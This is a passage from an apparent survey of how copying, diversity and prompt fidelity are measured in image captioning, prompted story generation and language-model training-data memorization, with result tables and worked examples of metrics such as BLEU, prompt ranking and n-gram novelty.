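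In the human row, people describing new photographs still produced a training caption 4.8% of the time, so some matches are coincidental and a captioning system doesn't need to reach zero. The recurrent network's rate of 60.3% is far higher, but it was not unusual. Devlin and colleagues note that up to 80% of the captions from a similar network, which Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) presented in *Show and Tell*, were identical to training captions.

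The two columns are not enough to calculate what share of the captions were both different from one another and absent from the training data. The limits derived in the worked example, which leave out fidelity, put that share between 17% and 47% for the detector system and between 0% and 33% for the recurrent network. These ranges overlap, so the detector system may not have written more such captions, even though it scored higher in both columns. For people, both limits round to 95%, far above those for any of the systems.

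The combined system chose from the same 500 candidates as the detector system, but the share of its chosen captions that appeared in the training data was twice as high. Many of the candidates must have been training captions, and the new ranking moved them to the top. Changing how a system selects sentences can therefore increase copying, even if the way it generates them stays the same.

### Overlap scores and human judgments

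Devlin and colleagues also compared the captions with human references and asked people to judge them. For each of 1,000 images, five judges saw the photograph with one system caption and one human caption, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called them equal.

| System | BLEU | Judged better than a human caption | Judged at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector system | 25.7 | 7.8% | 34.0% |
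| Recurrent network | 25.7 | 8.8% | 29.0% |
| Combined system | 27.3 | 5.7% | 34.2% |
| Retrieval | 26.0 | 5.5% | 27.6% |

Retrieval scores slightly higher on BLEU than the recurrent network and the detector system, but the judges put it last. Fang and colleagues give a margin of error of 2.5 points for the detector system's 34.0%. If the other margins are similar, the 1.4-point gap between retrieval and the recurrent network could easily be due to chance, while the detector system's lead over both is probably real.

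A high BLEU is weak evidence of good writing here, because human captions score lower than those from all four systems. Fang and colleagues measured a BLEU of 19.3 for captions written by people for the same test images. People choose different details and different words, while BLEU rewards the wording that most people share. The consensus step favors that shared wording, and it also helps systems that write their own sentences. *Deep Captioning with Multimodal Recurrent Neural Networks (m-RNN)* (2014) used the captions of similar training images to choose among a recurrent network's candidates, which raised BLEU from 28.0 to 30.5. On COCO's official test set, Devlin and colleagues found that a version of pure retrieval tied for second place on BLEU among eight automatic systems.

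Copying also prevents certain mistakes. The detector system uses only a few preceding words as context and sometimes produced captions such as "a slice of pizza sitting on top of it", where "it" refers to nothing. The recurrent network produced "a bedroom with a bed and a bed". Retrieved captions are generally fluent because people wrote them, but they may describe the wrong scene. The judges still preferred the detector system, which suggests that its advantage was in matching the image.

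### Familiar and unfamiliar images

To find out where copying works, Devlin and colleagues sorted the test images by their average similarity to the 50 closest training images. They then computed BLEU separately for the 20% of test images least similar to the training set and the 20% most similar.

| System | All images | Least similar fifth | Most similar fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector system | 25.7 | 20.9 | 29.9 |
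| Recurrent network | 25.7 | 18.8 | 32.0 |
| Combined system | 27.3 | 21.7 | 32.0 |
| Retrieval | 26.0 | 18.4 | 33.2 |

On familiar images, retrieval is best and the detector system worst. On unfamiliar ones, the detector system beats retrieval by 2.5 points and the recurrent network by 2.1. The averages don't show this because each system's strength on one kind of image offsets its weakness on the other. In the paper on retrieval, dividing the images into ten groups instead gives the same pattern for retrieval and the detector system.

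The reversal makes sense because familiar scenes have more close matches to copy from. A photograph of a surfer on a wave has hundreds in COCO, and at least one of their captions will probably fit. An unusual combination of objects may have no good match, so a system has to assemble the description from parts. COCO's makers searched for a fixed list of objects, so the test set contains many familiar scenes, and the overall average overstates how well copying works.

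An experiment in *Generating Natural Questions About an Image* (Mostafazadeh, Misra and colleagues, 2016) supports this explanation. It compared systems that ask a question about a photograph, such as what caused an accident, on COCO images and on a more varied set found by searching the web for events. On COCO images, the best retrieval system had a BLEU of 19.2 and the best recurrent network 14.2. On the event images, retrieval scored 11.8 and the same network 11.1. People rated the two almost equally on both sets, so retrieval's large lead on COCO came from word overlap, not from questions people liked better. A network trained only on event images had the highest BLEU on them, 12.3, but people gave its questions an average of 1.35 on a three-point scale, against 1.75 for retrieval.

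The detector system also scores lower on the event images than on COCO. When Mostafazadeh and colleagues ran the captioning system of Fang and colleagues on them, its BLEU was 10.1, against 29.1 on COCO. Even the least similar fifth of COCO is closer to the training data than photographs from elsewhere are.

### Why the ratings did not penalize copying

Devlin and colleagues suggest that people preferred the detector system because it copied less and handled unfamiliar images better. The combined system's results are hard to reconcile with the claim about copying. Judges rated it as highly as the detector system, even though it copied more than any other system that generated captions and had the lowest unique share of all.

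The image-text similarity model may explain the ratings better. Both top-rated systems used it to re-rank their sentences, and the other two did not. In an earlier test by Fang and colleagues, adding this model to a simpler version of the detector system raised the share of captions judged at least as good as a person's from 20.8% to 23.3%. That difference is within the margin of error, so the evidence is only suggestive. The combined system also did best on the least similar images, which shows that a system can copy often and still perform well on unfamiliar scenes.

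People who judge one image at a time cannot notice captions repeated across images. The recurrent network described one photograph as "a close up of a plate of food". If it gave the same caption to 20 photographs of meals, 20 sets of judges could each reasonably accept it. The judges also did not see the training captions, so they could not recognize a copy.

Whether it matters that a caption fits more than one photograph depends on the use. A blind person who wants one photograph described loses nothing if the same sentence also describes others. Someone searching an archive for a particular meal is worse off, because the caption doesn't distinguish that meal from similar ones.

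A test for the second use reverses the task. A program is given a caption and has to find the image it came from, which is prompt ranking in the opposite direction. If 20 images share one caption, the program can pick the right one only one time in 20 on average. *Where to put the Image in an Image Caption Generator* (2017) reports a retrieval test of this kind, but with captions written by people. It also reports the seen-in-training share, which it calls "parroting". *CaptionSmiths* (2025) applied the test to generated captions and found that the source image was harder to find when the caption was more generic.

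### Checks on other collections

Two other studies suggest that the amount of copying depends heavily on the data. Tan and Chan (2017), in *Phrase-based Image Captioning with Hierarchical LSTM Model*, compared an ordinary recurrent network with one that first writes phrases such as "a brown dog" and then fits them into a sentence. On COCO, the ordinary network had a unique share of 38% and a seen-in-training share of 64%, close to the figures of Devlin and colleagues. The phrase-based network's shares were 46% and 49%. Its BLEU was also slightly higher (25.8 against 25.2), so the extra variety did not reduce overlap with human captions.

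On Flickr8k, only 11% of the ordinary network's captions had appeared in the training data. Flickr8k has about 30,000 training captions, while COCO has more than half a million, so a short sentence had far fewer to match, and the lower share doesn't show that the network's captions were more original. Human captions also matched less often on Flickr8k, 1.2% of the time against 5.6% on COCO.

The way a network searches for its sentence also affects diversity and copying. When Tan and Chan let the ordinary network keep 20 partial sentences at each step instead of 3, the share of its COCO captions that were unique fell from 38% to 25%, and the share that appeared in the training data rose from 64% to 77%. A wider search finds more probable sentences, and on COCO those are more often stock captions.

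Hessel, Savva and Wilber (2015), in *Image Representations and New Domains in Neural Image Captioning*, found even more repetition when they trained a network to generate recipe titles from photographs of food. It produced about 300 different titles for 6,117 images, a unique share of 5%. They contrast this with about 20% on Flickr8k, but that figure came from only 1,000 images, and the unique share tends to fall as the sample grows. The titles were also short, averaging 4.5 words, and used a small vocabulary.

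The same study gives an extreme example of how repetition can score well on word overlap. Giving every photograph the title "ice cream" scored 35.4 on BLEU-1, the version of BLEU that counts only single words. Copying the title of the most similar photograph scored 20.5, and the best network scored 46.2. The scoring method inflated all these numbers, but the fixed title still beat simple retrieval.

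### Captioning since 2015

Later researchers developed scores that combine variety with accuracy. *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning* (2020) introduced AllSPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in several captions of one image with those in the human references. A caption that adds something correct can raise the score, while variety that comes from errors lowers it. Because AllSPICE measures variety only among captions of the same image, it would not detect one caption repeated across many photographs. *From Show to Tell* (2021), a survey, distinguishes variety among captions of one image from variety across images, and recommends combining diversity scores with others.

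Captions have changed more than the scores used to evaluate them. Current models write detailed descriptions, often several sentences long. In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) call COCO, whose captions average ten words, clearly outdated for testing these models. They collected more than 6,000 human comparisons between detailed descriptions by 14 models and by people. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, matched or surpassed the human writers. In 2015, the best systems' captions were at least as good as a person's only about a third of the time. In *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) point out that BLEU and similar scores do not use the image, and they question whether conventional scores still work for longer captions.

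Exact matching is also less useful for long descriptions, since two paragraphs can share most of their phrasing and still count as different. Repetition now appears in stock phrases. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) found that a classifier could tell almost perfectly which model had written a caption, and lists distinguishing phrases such as "image depicts", "overall impression" and "lighting suggests". A model could use the same phrases in every description and still have a unique share of 100%. The comparisons that Cheng and colleagues collected would not penalize this repetition either, because their judges, like those in 2015, compared captions for one image at a time.

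## Stories written from prompts

A one-line premise restricts a story much less than a photograph restricts its caption. Two good stories written for the same prompt may share no characters or events, so word overlap with a human reference is a poor measure of fidelity. Researchers had to find other ways to test whether a program's stories were related to their prompts. The seen-in-training share is no more useful for whole stories than for long captions.

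### The WritingPrompts data

Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, collected three years of posts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post a premise and others reply with stories. The WritingPrompts collection has 303,358 prompt-story pairs, and many prompts have several stories. Prompts average 28 words and stories 735. Writers should take inspiration from the prompt but don't have to meet every requirement in it, so some of the human stories depart from their prompts too.

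The collection is old but still in use. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) compare base and instruction-tuned models on it, partly because people wrote the stories before language models were widespread. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) takes its human baseline for short fiction from the same source.

Fan and colleagues found that ordinary networks trained on these pairs tended to ignore the prompt. Such networks learn to predict the next word, and the few words before it usually help more with this than a premise several paragraphs back. To address the problem, they built the Fusion Model. They trained one network, froze it, and then trained a second network with access to the first one's internal state, so that the second could learn what the first had not. In a story for the prompt "Gates of Hell", the first network mostly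 supplied common words and punctuation, while the second supplied rarer words such as "horned".

To test fidelity, human judges matched three shuffled stories to their three prompts. Fusion improved the judges' accuracy by 7%. Averaging the predictions of two ordinary networks did not improve it, although the averaged pair had nearly the same perplexity as the Fusion Model (36.93 against 36.56). Perplexity therefore did not reflect a difference in fidelity that readers could detect.

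Fan and colleagues also tested retrieval, which returned the story paired with the most similar training prompt. As with captions, retrieval performed strongly, and judges matched its stories to prompts about as well as they matched the Fusion Model's. But when several stories were retrieved per prompt, relevance fell quickly because each further story came from a less similar prompt.

Fan and colleagues analysed copying only briefly. In 500 generated stories of 150 words each, the longest sequence shared with a training story averaged 8.9 words for the Fusion Model, 10.2 for an ordinary network and 150 for retrieval. (They call this the longest common subsequence, a term that normally permits gaps, but such low figures make sense only for unbroken runs.) They conclude that the Fusion Model doesn't copy directly, which is probably right, since nine words can be a stock phrase. But they don't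 report the same measure for new human stories, so it is hard to know how much of the 8.9 is coincidence.

### Prompt ranking

Fan and colleagues also introduced prompt ranking, which works in four steps:

1. Take a story that a person wrote for a test prompt.
2. Compute the probability that the model gives the story after its true prompt.
3. Replace the prompt with each of nine others, drawn at random from the test set, and compute the story's probability again each time.
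4. Count a success if the story is most probable after its true prompt.

Ranking accuracy is the share of successes, usually over 1,000 stories, and chance is 10%.

The story $y$ is the same in all ten comparisons, and only the prompt $x$ changes. Subtracting the story's general probability from every score therefore leaves the order unchanged, and the test in effect ranks the prompts by

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$$

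Li and colleagues used this quantity, with $\lambda = 1$, to choose among replies to one message. In prompt ranking, the text stays fixed and the prompt varies, so a story does not score better for being bland or strange.

A ranking test can detect that a model uses the prompt even when perplexity barely changes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a 150-word story has a log-probability of −600 after its true prompt and −603 after the best decoy. The true prompt makes the story about 20 times more probable, because $e^3 \approx 20$, so the model easily passes the ranking test. But the perplexity per word is $e^{600/150} = 54.6$ with the true prompt and $e^{603/150} = 55.7$ with the decoy, so a model could ignore the prompt entirely and have a perplexity only 2% higher.

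A model with high ranking accuracy might still stray from the prompt when it writes its own story, because the test measures how well it matches prompts to human stories. The version that Wang and colleagues used to detect template collapse avoids this problem by scoring the model's own output. Random decoys are also easy to reject. If only one of ten prompts mentions a dragon, the word "dragon" in the story may be enough to identify the right prompt.

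### GPT-2 against the Fusion Model

*Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See, Pappu and colleagues, 2019) compared the Fusion Model with the smallest version of GPT-2. GPT-2 had 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the Fusion Model had 255 million. GPT-2 had no special mechanism for following prompts, but OpenAI had already trained it on 40 gigabytes of web text, about 45 times as much as WritingPrompts contains. See and colleagues then trained it further on WritingPrompts, leaving out prompt-story pairs too long for it to process.

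| Test on human-written stories | GPT-2 | Fusion Model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt ranking accuracy | 80.16% | 39.8% | 10% |
| Perplexity per word | 31.54 | 37.54 | – |
| Error rate on swapped sentences | 2.17% | 3.44% | 93.33% |

In the swapped-sentence test, the model had to give the first 15 sentences of a story a higher probability than any of 14 versions in which two neighboring sentences had changed places.

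GPT-2 leads in prompt ranking even though the other model was built specifically to use the prompt. See and colleagues suspect that GPT-2's architecture helps it refer back to earlier text. The two models also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't show how much of the lead comes from the architecture.

Fan and colleagues had reported a ranking accuracy of 16.3% for the Fusion Model, less than half of what See and colleagues measured. When See and colleagues sent them the new code, Fan and colleagues suggested that their own software might have changed between the experiment and its release. Comparing the new 80.16% with the old 16.3% would greatly overstate the gap, so ranking accuracies are safe to compare only when the same code produced them.

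Comparing perplexities requires similar care, because GPT-2 predicts pieces of words and the Fusion Model predicts whole words. If a passage of 100 words splits into 130 pieces and has a total log-probability of −345, its perplexity is 31.5 per word but only 14.2 per piece. See and colleagues calculated perplexity per word for both models. DeLucia, Mueller and colleagues (2020) did not convert their figures in *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation*, and they warn that their 19.34 for a larger GPT-2 is not directly comparable with their 39.03 for the Fusion Model.

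See and colleagues had models write stories, which none of these tests involves. Each model wrote 1,000 stories of 150 words at each of several values of k in top-k sampling, from k = 1 (greedy decoding) to the whole vocabulary. The researchers computed distinct-n within each story, and the equal lengths remove its usual bias toward shorter texts.

At k = 10, the value Fan and colleagues had used, the Fusion Model's distinct-1 was 42.4%, compared with 60.0% for human stories. In a 150-word story, that is about 64 different words instead of 90. As k rose, distinct-n rose for both models and approached the human level, which GPT-2 reached at k = 2,000 for single words and k = 600 for runs of three words. GPT-2 was trained on 45 times as much text as the Fusion Model and was slightly less repetitive at most settings, but the gap was negligible compared with the effect of k.

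As the stories became more varied, they became less faithful to the prompt. See and colleagues measured the average embedding similarity between the prompt and each sentence of the story, and it fell for both models as k rose. GPT-2's stories were closer to the prompt than the Fusion Model's at every k.

Stories with human-level distinct-n could still be worse than human stories. Given a prompt about the first dream in a world without sleep, GPT-2 at k = 1,000 wrote about a narrator who hires a dog and tries to use it to drive a car across a lawn. The sentences are grammatical and their vocabulary is varied, but GPT-2's sentence structure at this setting was less varied than that of human stories. When See and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, distinct-3 did not reach the human level until k = 6,000, ten times the value needed for words.

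### Why one value of k is not enough

Fan and colleagues, like most researchers at the time, evaluated their system at a single sampling setting. The invented scores below follow the pattern See and colleagues found and show how comparing systems at only one setting each can mislead.

| System and setting | Distinct-1 | Similarity to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A, k = 10 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| A, k = 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
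| B, k = 10 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| B, k = 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.26 |

The full table shows that B is slightly more varied and clearly more faithful than A at both k = 10 and k = 1,000, and that most of the difference in variety comes from k. A paper that tested only A at k = 1,000 and B at k = 10 would report that A is more varied and B more faithful. Swapping the settings would reverse both conclusions.

Using the same k for both systems helps but isn't enough for a fair comparison. The Fusion Model has a vocabulary of 104,960 words and GPT-2 has one of 50,257 word pieces, so the ten most probable options can cover a different share of the probability in each. The ranking of two systems may also change as k grows. A safer comparison would plot diversity against fidelity for each system across many settings and check whether one curve stays above the other.

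See and colleagues had no human ratings, so they could not tell which k gave the best stories. DeLucia and colleagues collected ratings, but for a larger GPT-2 and top-p sampling. At each of several values of p, five people rated each of 100 stories for interest, coherence, fluency and relevance to the prompt. The best value was p = 0.7 for everything except interest, which peaked at p = 0.9. Greedy decoding and unrestricted sampling did worse. From p = 0.5 upwards, relevance did not differ significantly between neighboring values of p. The ratings are noisy, with an agreement of 0.10 to 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic scores, including distinct-n, did not correlate well with any of the four ratings.

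They also applied a penalty on generic text, which Li and colleagues had devised for conversation, to the first 20 tokens of each story. A small penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) improved all four ratings. Raising it to 0.2 made the stories more interesting and relevant but less fluent and coherent, and larger values tended to lower every rating.

### Too much overlap with the prompt

Similarity to the prompt is a reasonable check for drift, but more similarity is not always better. See and colleagues counted how many of a story's n-grams also occurred in its prompt. Below k = 100, GPT-2's stories generally overlapped with their prompts much more than human stories did.

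In one prompt, England's biggest secret is that the queen's life grows longer every time people say "long live the queen". At k = 10, GPT-2 used the word "queen" three times in a single sentence and never got to the secret. The opening of the human story doesn't contain the word. Its narrator, Charles Windsor, lies on his deathbed while his mother is "still going strong". Counting the word would rate GPT-2's text as more faithful, although the person had understood the premise and developed it. The Fusion Model's story at k = 10, about a frightened child and a father's visit, had no evident connection with the prompt.

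As with perplexity, the human level of overlap with the prompt is a better target than an extreme value. A program that only repeated the prompt would have perfect overlap. It might also score well on n-gram novelty, because a new prompt contains phrases that are not in the training data. When Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2020) collected human ratings for *Content Planning for Neural Story Generation with Aristotelian Rescoring*, they defined a relevant story as one that stays on topic throughout and told raters not to give credit for a few repeated key phrases.

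### Repetition within and between stories

A generator can avoid repetition within each story and still produce much the same story every time. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measured both kinds of repetition, using the share of three-word sequences that recur within a story and the share that recur between stories. Their system writes an outline, revises it with classifiers trained to recognize well-ordered plots, and then writes the story. They compared it with a version that doesn't revise the outline, a version with no outline, and two earlier systems, one by Mao and colleagues and one by Guan and colleagues.

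| System | Type/token ratio (%) | Repetition within stories (%) | Repetition between stories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao | 6.6 | 5.68 | 27.5 |
| Guan | 2.3 | 0.60 | 56.1 |
| No outline | 1.5 | 0.22 | 65.1 |
| Unrevised outline | 1.4 | 0.11 | 63.8 |
| Revised outline | 1.5 | 0.12 | 64.1 |

(The type/token ratios are tiny because they evidently pool all 1,000 stories.)

The Mao system had by far the richest vocabulary and the least repetition between stories, but human raters gave it and the Guan system extremely low scores because their text sometimes broke down into nonsense. Asked for the most beautiful end to the universe, the Mao system produced a passage about an exercise on Mars, record holders and a caterpillar. Few other stories will share phrases with such a passage, so it keeps repetition between stories low. The only automatic score that indicated the problem was repetition within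 stories, which was by far the highest for the Mao system.

The three other systems have almost identical results in the table. But when raters compared pairs of stories written for the same prompt, they preferred the revised-outline system to the other two on both relevance and overall quality.

*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, a 2021 thesis, trained GPT-2 on the Harry Potter books and had it continue passages from them by greedy decoding. The ordinary model repeated phrases such as "I'm not going to tell you what happened" until it reached the length limit. A second model was trained with a penalty for repeating its own words, which cut the share of repeated four-word runs within a text from 58.4% to 0.4%, below the 0.7% in the books themselves. But the continuations became more similar to one another, with Self-BLEU rising from 0.65 to 0.78.

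Whether the opening passage was about spilled scrambled eggs or Hermione losing her patience, the continuation drifted to the Ministry of Magic or to getting back to Hogwarts. Drift toward the same subject matter lowers diversity between texts, whereas random drift would raise it. Judged only by repetition within each text, the penalty would have looked like a complete success.

### Test prompts that match training prompts

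As with photographs, copying works better when the test prompts resemble the training prompts. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that WritingPrompts has only 107,665 different prompts among its 303,358 pairs, and that many of these are variations on a few popular topics ("mostly aliens"). Before choosing 110 prompts for human evaluation, they removed the 72% of test prompts that matched a training prompt when common words such as "the" were ignored.

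The 72% probably doesn't apply to all research on WritingPrompts. Fan and colleagues set aside 5% of the prompts for testing, which should keep stories for the same prompt together, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues re-split the data themselves. The average prompt has nearly three stories, so if they assigned prompt-story pairs at random, most test prompts would have had another story in the training set. With either method, reworded versions of the same prompt can end up in both sets. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, give the example of two prompts about the one dentist in ten who won't recommend a toothpaste. They compared the prompts' embeddings and removed one prompt from each pair that was too similar.

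This kind of overlap can make a system look better at following prompts than it is. A model that was trained on five stories about the tenth dentist can reuse their ideas for a sixth, and the result will score as a relevant, faithful answer to a new prompt. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect that this overlap explains part of the gap between published results on WritingPrompts and performance elsewhere.

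### Current models

Current models follow prompts far better than GPT-2 did, but their stories for the same prompt are very similar. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with stories people had written for the same 44 prompts on the forum. Each judgment identified which of two candidate stories had a narrative closer to that of a reference story for the same prompt. An automatic method made most of these judgments, and it agreed with people 82% of the time in a test on 100 comparisons.

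When one candidate story came from the same model as the reference, it was usually closer to the reference than the other candidate was, in 80% to 90% of cases for most of the larger models. When a person wrote the reference, another person's story was closer to it than a model's only 30.8% of the time. The human stories may vary partly because the forum lets writers depart from the prompt. Neither raising the temperature nor telling the models what to avoid made their stories much more varied.

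Solati Dehkordi and Lampos tried to increase variety by training two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and also measured fidelity. Their method, DivLM, first trains the model on fiction and then rewards it for sets of stories that differ in genre, tone, style and names. On Llama they also tested two earlier methods for increasing diversity, DQO and DDPO. Each model wrote ten stories for each of 100 prompts from WritingPrompts. A language model judged whether each story followed its prompt and whether it was complete, and assigned it to one of nine genres, three tones and three styles. Coverage is the average share of those categories that appears among the ten stories for a prompt.

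| Model | Follows prompt | Complete | Genre coverage | Tone coverage | Style coverage | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 99.7% | 72.6% | 21.0% | 60.3% | 54.2% | 0.125 |
| Llama, fiction training only | 99.5% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 71.7% | 68.4% | 0.174 |
| Llama, DQO | 99.9% | 98.3% | 22.6% | 57.2% | 54.2% | 0.135 |
| Llama, DDPO | 83.4% | 1.7% | 34.1% | 85.3% | 65.7% | 0.236 |
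| Llama, DivLM | 98.1% | 98.5% | 38.2% | 83.2% | 80.1% | 0.226 |
| Gemma, original | 99.9% | 63.3% | 22.4% | 65.7% | 54.2% | 0.124 |
| Gemma, fiction training only | 99.8% | 12.8% | 26.5% | 76.1% | 62.3% | 0.152 |
| Gemma, DivLM | 99.0% | 97.9% | 31.2% | 74.1% | 81.1% | 0.179 |

For each prompt, the original Llama model wrote stories in about two of the nine genres, and with DivLM it wrote in between three and four. Many prompts imply a genre, so covering all nine is not a sensible goal. Little of DivLM's added variety came from straying from the prompts, since the number of stories that did so rose only from 3 to 19 in 1,000. The judge agreed with human labels about 90% of the time on whether a story fit its prompt, so this small increase may not be real.

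DDPO had the highest embedding distance, the conventional diversity score in the table, and the highest tone coverage. But 166 of its 1,000 stories missed their prompts and only 17 were complete. About 60% also contained comments outside the story, such as remarks to the user, which may account for some of the measured distance. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also asked people to rate sets of five stories on a scale from 1 to 5. DDPO got 1.79 for quality and 2.95 for diversity, while DivLM got 4.02 and 3.87. The diversity ratings reversed the order given by embedding distance. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people hesitate to call a set diverse when its stories are bad. The human ratings also matter because DivLM's training rewarded variety in the same categories that the coverage scores count, so its high coverage was to be expected.

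DivLM guards against empty variety with a validity test, a check that an output is usable before it may count towards diversity. During training, each story gets a quality score $R_{\text{qual}}$, which is the share it passes of three checks: following the prompt, being complete and containing no outside comments. Badly malformed text gets −1 instead. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{qual}} & \text{if } R_{\text{qual}} < \tau \\ R_{\text{qual}} + R_{\text{div}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

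where $R_{\text{div}}$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the story adds to the variety of its set. The threshold $\tau$ was 2/3, so a story needed to pass only two of the three checks. A complete story with no outside comments could ignore its prompt and still collect the diversity reward, at a cost of 1/3 in quality. The high rate of prompt-following suggests that the models rarely took advantage of this, but a stricter test would make following the prompt compulsory.

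Human stories for the same prompts had an average embedding distance of 0.297, still well above DivLM's 0.226 on Llama. Raising the temperature did not bring the original Llama model up to DivLM's level in this study either. The original model reached 0.138 at temperature 1.2, while DivLM reached 0.215 at the lower temperature of 0.8.

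## How much text language models copy from their training data

Searching the training data for whole outputs works for ten-word captions but not for long texts, where one changed word is enough to hide a copied article. Fan and colleagues searched for shorter matches in their generated stories, but they didn't measure how often such matches occur in new human stories. Later studies added that comparison, and their results depended heavily on which human texts they chose.

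### Novelty curves and longest matches

No single run length is enough to detect copying. Most word pairs in any text, whether written by a person or a model, already appear in a large corpus, but a run of 50 words almost never recurs unless it was copied. This is another reason to plot n-gram novelty as a curve over many values of n. If the curve is still below 100% at n = 50, the text probably includes some long copied passages.

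Merrill and colleagues derive the whole curve from one number per token, the length of the longest run that ends at that token and also occurs in the training data. Take the faithful sentence from the first section, "the dog dug in the sand", with the training sentences "the dog ran along the beach" and "a child played in the sand":

| Word | the | dog | dug | in | the | sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
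| Longest match ending here | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last word gets 3 because "in the sand" occurs in the training data and "dug in the sand" does not. A run of n words is new exactly when the longest match at its final word is shorter than n. If a text has $N$ words, and $c_n$ of them have a longest match shorter than n, then

$$\text{novelty}(n) = \frac{c_n - (n-1)}{N - (n-1)}$$

The subtractions remove the first n − 1 words, which come too early to end a run of n words. For n = 3, five of the six words have a match shorter than 3, so the novelty is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 3/4.

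The mean of the six matches is 1.5 and the maximum is 3. The mean summarizes copying at all lengths, and the maximum gives the longest copied passage. Long copies raise the mean sharply because the match grows by one with each copied token. In a 1,000-token text copied in full, the matches run from 1 to 1,000 and average 500.5. If one text in 100 were such a copy and the others averaged 5, the overall mean would double to about 10, while novelty at n = 100 would still be about 99%.

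### Searching a whole corpus

Comparing every run in an output with every position in a large training set would take far too long, so researchers first build an index, usually a suffix array. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) illustrate it with the word "banana" in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end. In alphabetical order, the suffixes of "banana" are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", and the index stores only their starting positions (6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3). Every run of letters in the word is the beginning of some suffix, and suffixes with the same beginning sit next to each other. To find "nan", a program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain it and repeats. Each step halves the list, so a search through a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps.

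Merrill and colleagues use a faster index, a network of states in which each link stands for one or more tokens of training text. The program reads an output token by token and follows the matching links. When no link fits the next token, it shortens the current match from the front until one does. This always gives the longest match ending at the current token, and the search time depends on the length of the output but not on the size of the corpus. The index needs more storage than a suffix array, at 29 bytes per training token compared with 7. They indexed the Pile, a collection of 334 billion tokens from web pages, books, code and other text, so at that rate the index needs nearly 10 terabytes.

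Newer tools have reduced the computing resources such searches need. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) compresses its index to 0.44 times the size of the text, about 7% of what an ordinary suffix array needs. *OLMoTrace* (2025) finds the longest matches between an output and trillions of training tokens. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) also allows for substituted, inserted and deleted words, so it would still find a copied article if one word were changed. These tools all need the training data, which the developers of most leading models do not release.

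### Copying in GPT-2 and earlier models

McCoy and colleagues released RAVEN, a set of novelty tests, in 2021 and published it in a journal in 2023. They applied it to GPT-2, trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages, and to three smaller models with different architectures, all trained on the same 103 million words of Wikipedia. They gave each model 1,000 openings from text outside its training set and had it write about 1,000 words after each one, using top-k sampling with k = 40. The human baseline was the original text that followed each opening.

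| Text | New word pairs | New runs of three words |
|---|---|---|
| The three Wikipedia models | 2–3% | 17–22% |
| Human continuations | 6% | 31% |

The models' text repeated short phrases from the training data more than human text did, but for runs of more than six words it was more novel than the human text. GPT-2 followed the same general pattern. McCoy and colleagues show how familiar short phrases can form new longer ones, using a training sentence that mentions alligators resembling crocodiles and dolphins resembling sharks. A model that writes "alligators resemble sharks" has produced a new run of three words from two familiar pairs.

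Every model that McCoy and colleagues tested copied at least one passage of 100 words or more, and several of GPT-2's 1,000-word texts appeared in full in its training data. They suspected that repetition in the training data was the cause. The Wikipedia training set has 159 articles about individual years of the Boat Race, the rowing contest between Oxford and Cambridge, and these articles share many sentences. All three models trained on Wikipedia produced the same 100-word passage about the race, which occurs 56 times in the training set.

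Lee and colleagues tested whether repetition in the training data explains copying by removing it before training. They used C4, a large collection of web pages in which one 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurs more than 60,000 times. They trained one model on the original collection, a second on a version without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more, and a third on a version without near-duplicate pages. After one pass through its training data, each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. Copied runs of at least 50 tokens made up 1.9% of the first model's output, compared with 0.14% for the second and 0.19% for the third. Removing the repetition did not generally make the models worse at predicting new text, so most of this copying was unnecessary for good prediction.

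### A human baseline that was itself copied

Merrill and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale with Pythia, a family of eight base models trained on the Pile. Each model wrote 500 texts of 1,000 tokens, normally without a prompt or any restriction on sampling. The human baseline was initially the Pile's held-out text, but many of those documents overlapped with the training data. Of the held-out documents, 25.0% shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, 13.6% shared a run of 100, and 2.4% matched it word for word for all 1,000 tokens.

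A rough calculation supports treating this as contamination. If nine tokens in ten carry at least 1.8 bits of uncertainty, a run of 23 tokens carries about 37 bits, enough for more than 100 billion different runs. The Pile has only a few times as many positions, and each additional token roughly triples the number of possible runs. Runs much longer than 23 tokens should therefore almost never recur by chance.

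Merrill and colleagues added a second baseline of Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's collection ended. The choice of baseline reverses the conclusion:

| Text | Mean longest match (tokens) | Longest copied run (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out Pile text | 29.94 | 1,000 |
| Later human text | 4.74 | 66 |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 6.19 | 376 |
| The same model at temperature 0.5 | 14.22 | 983 |
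| The same model with top-p, p = 0.85 | 15.02 | 992 |
| The same model at temperature 1.1 | 4.34 | 375 |

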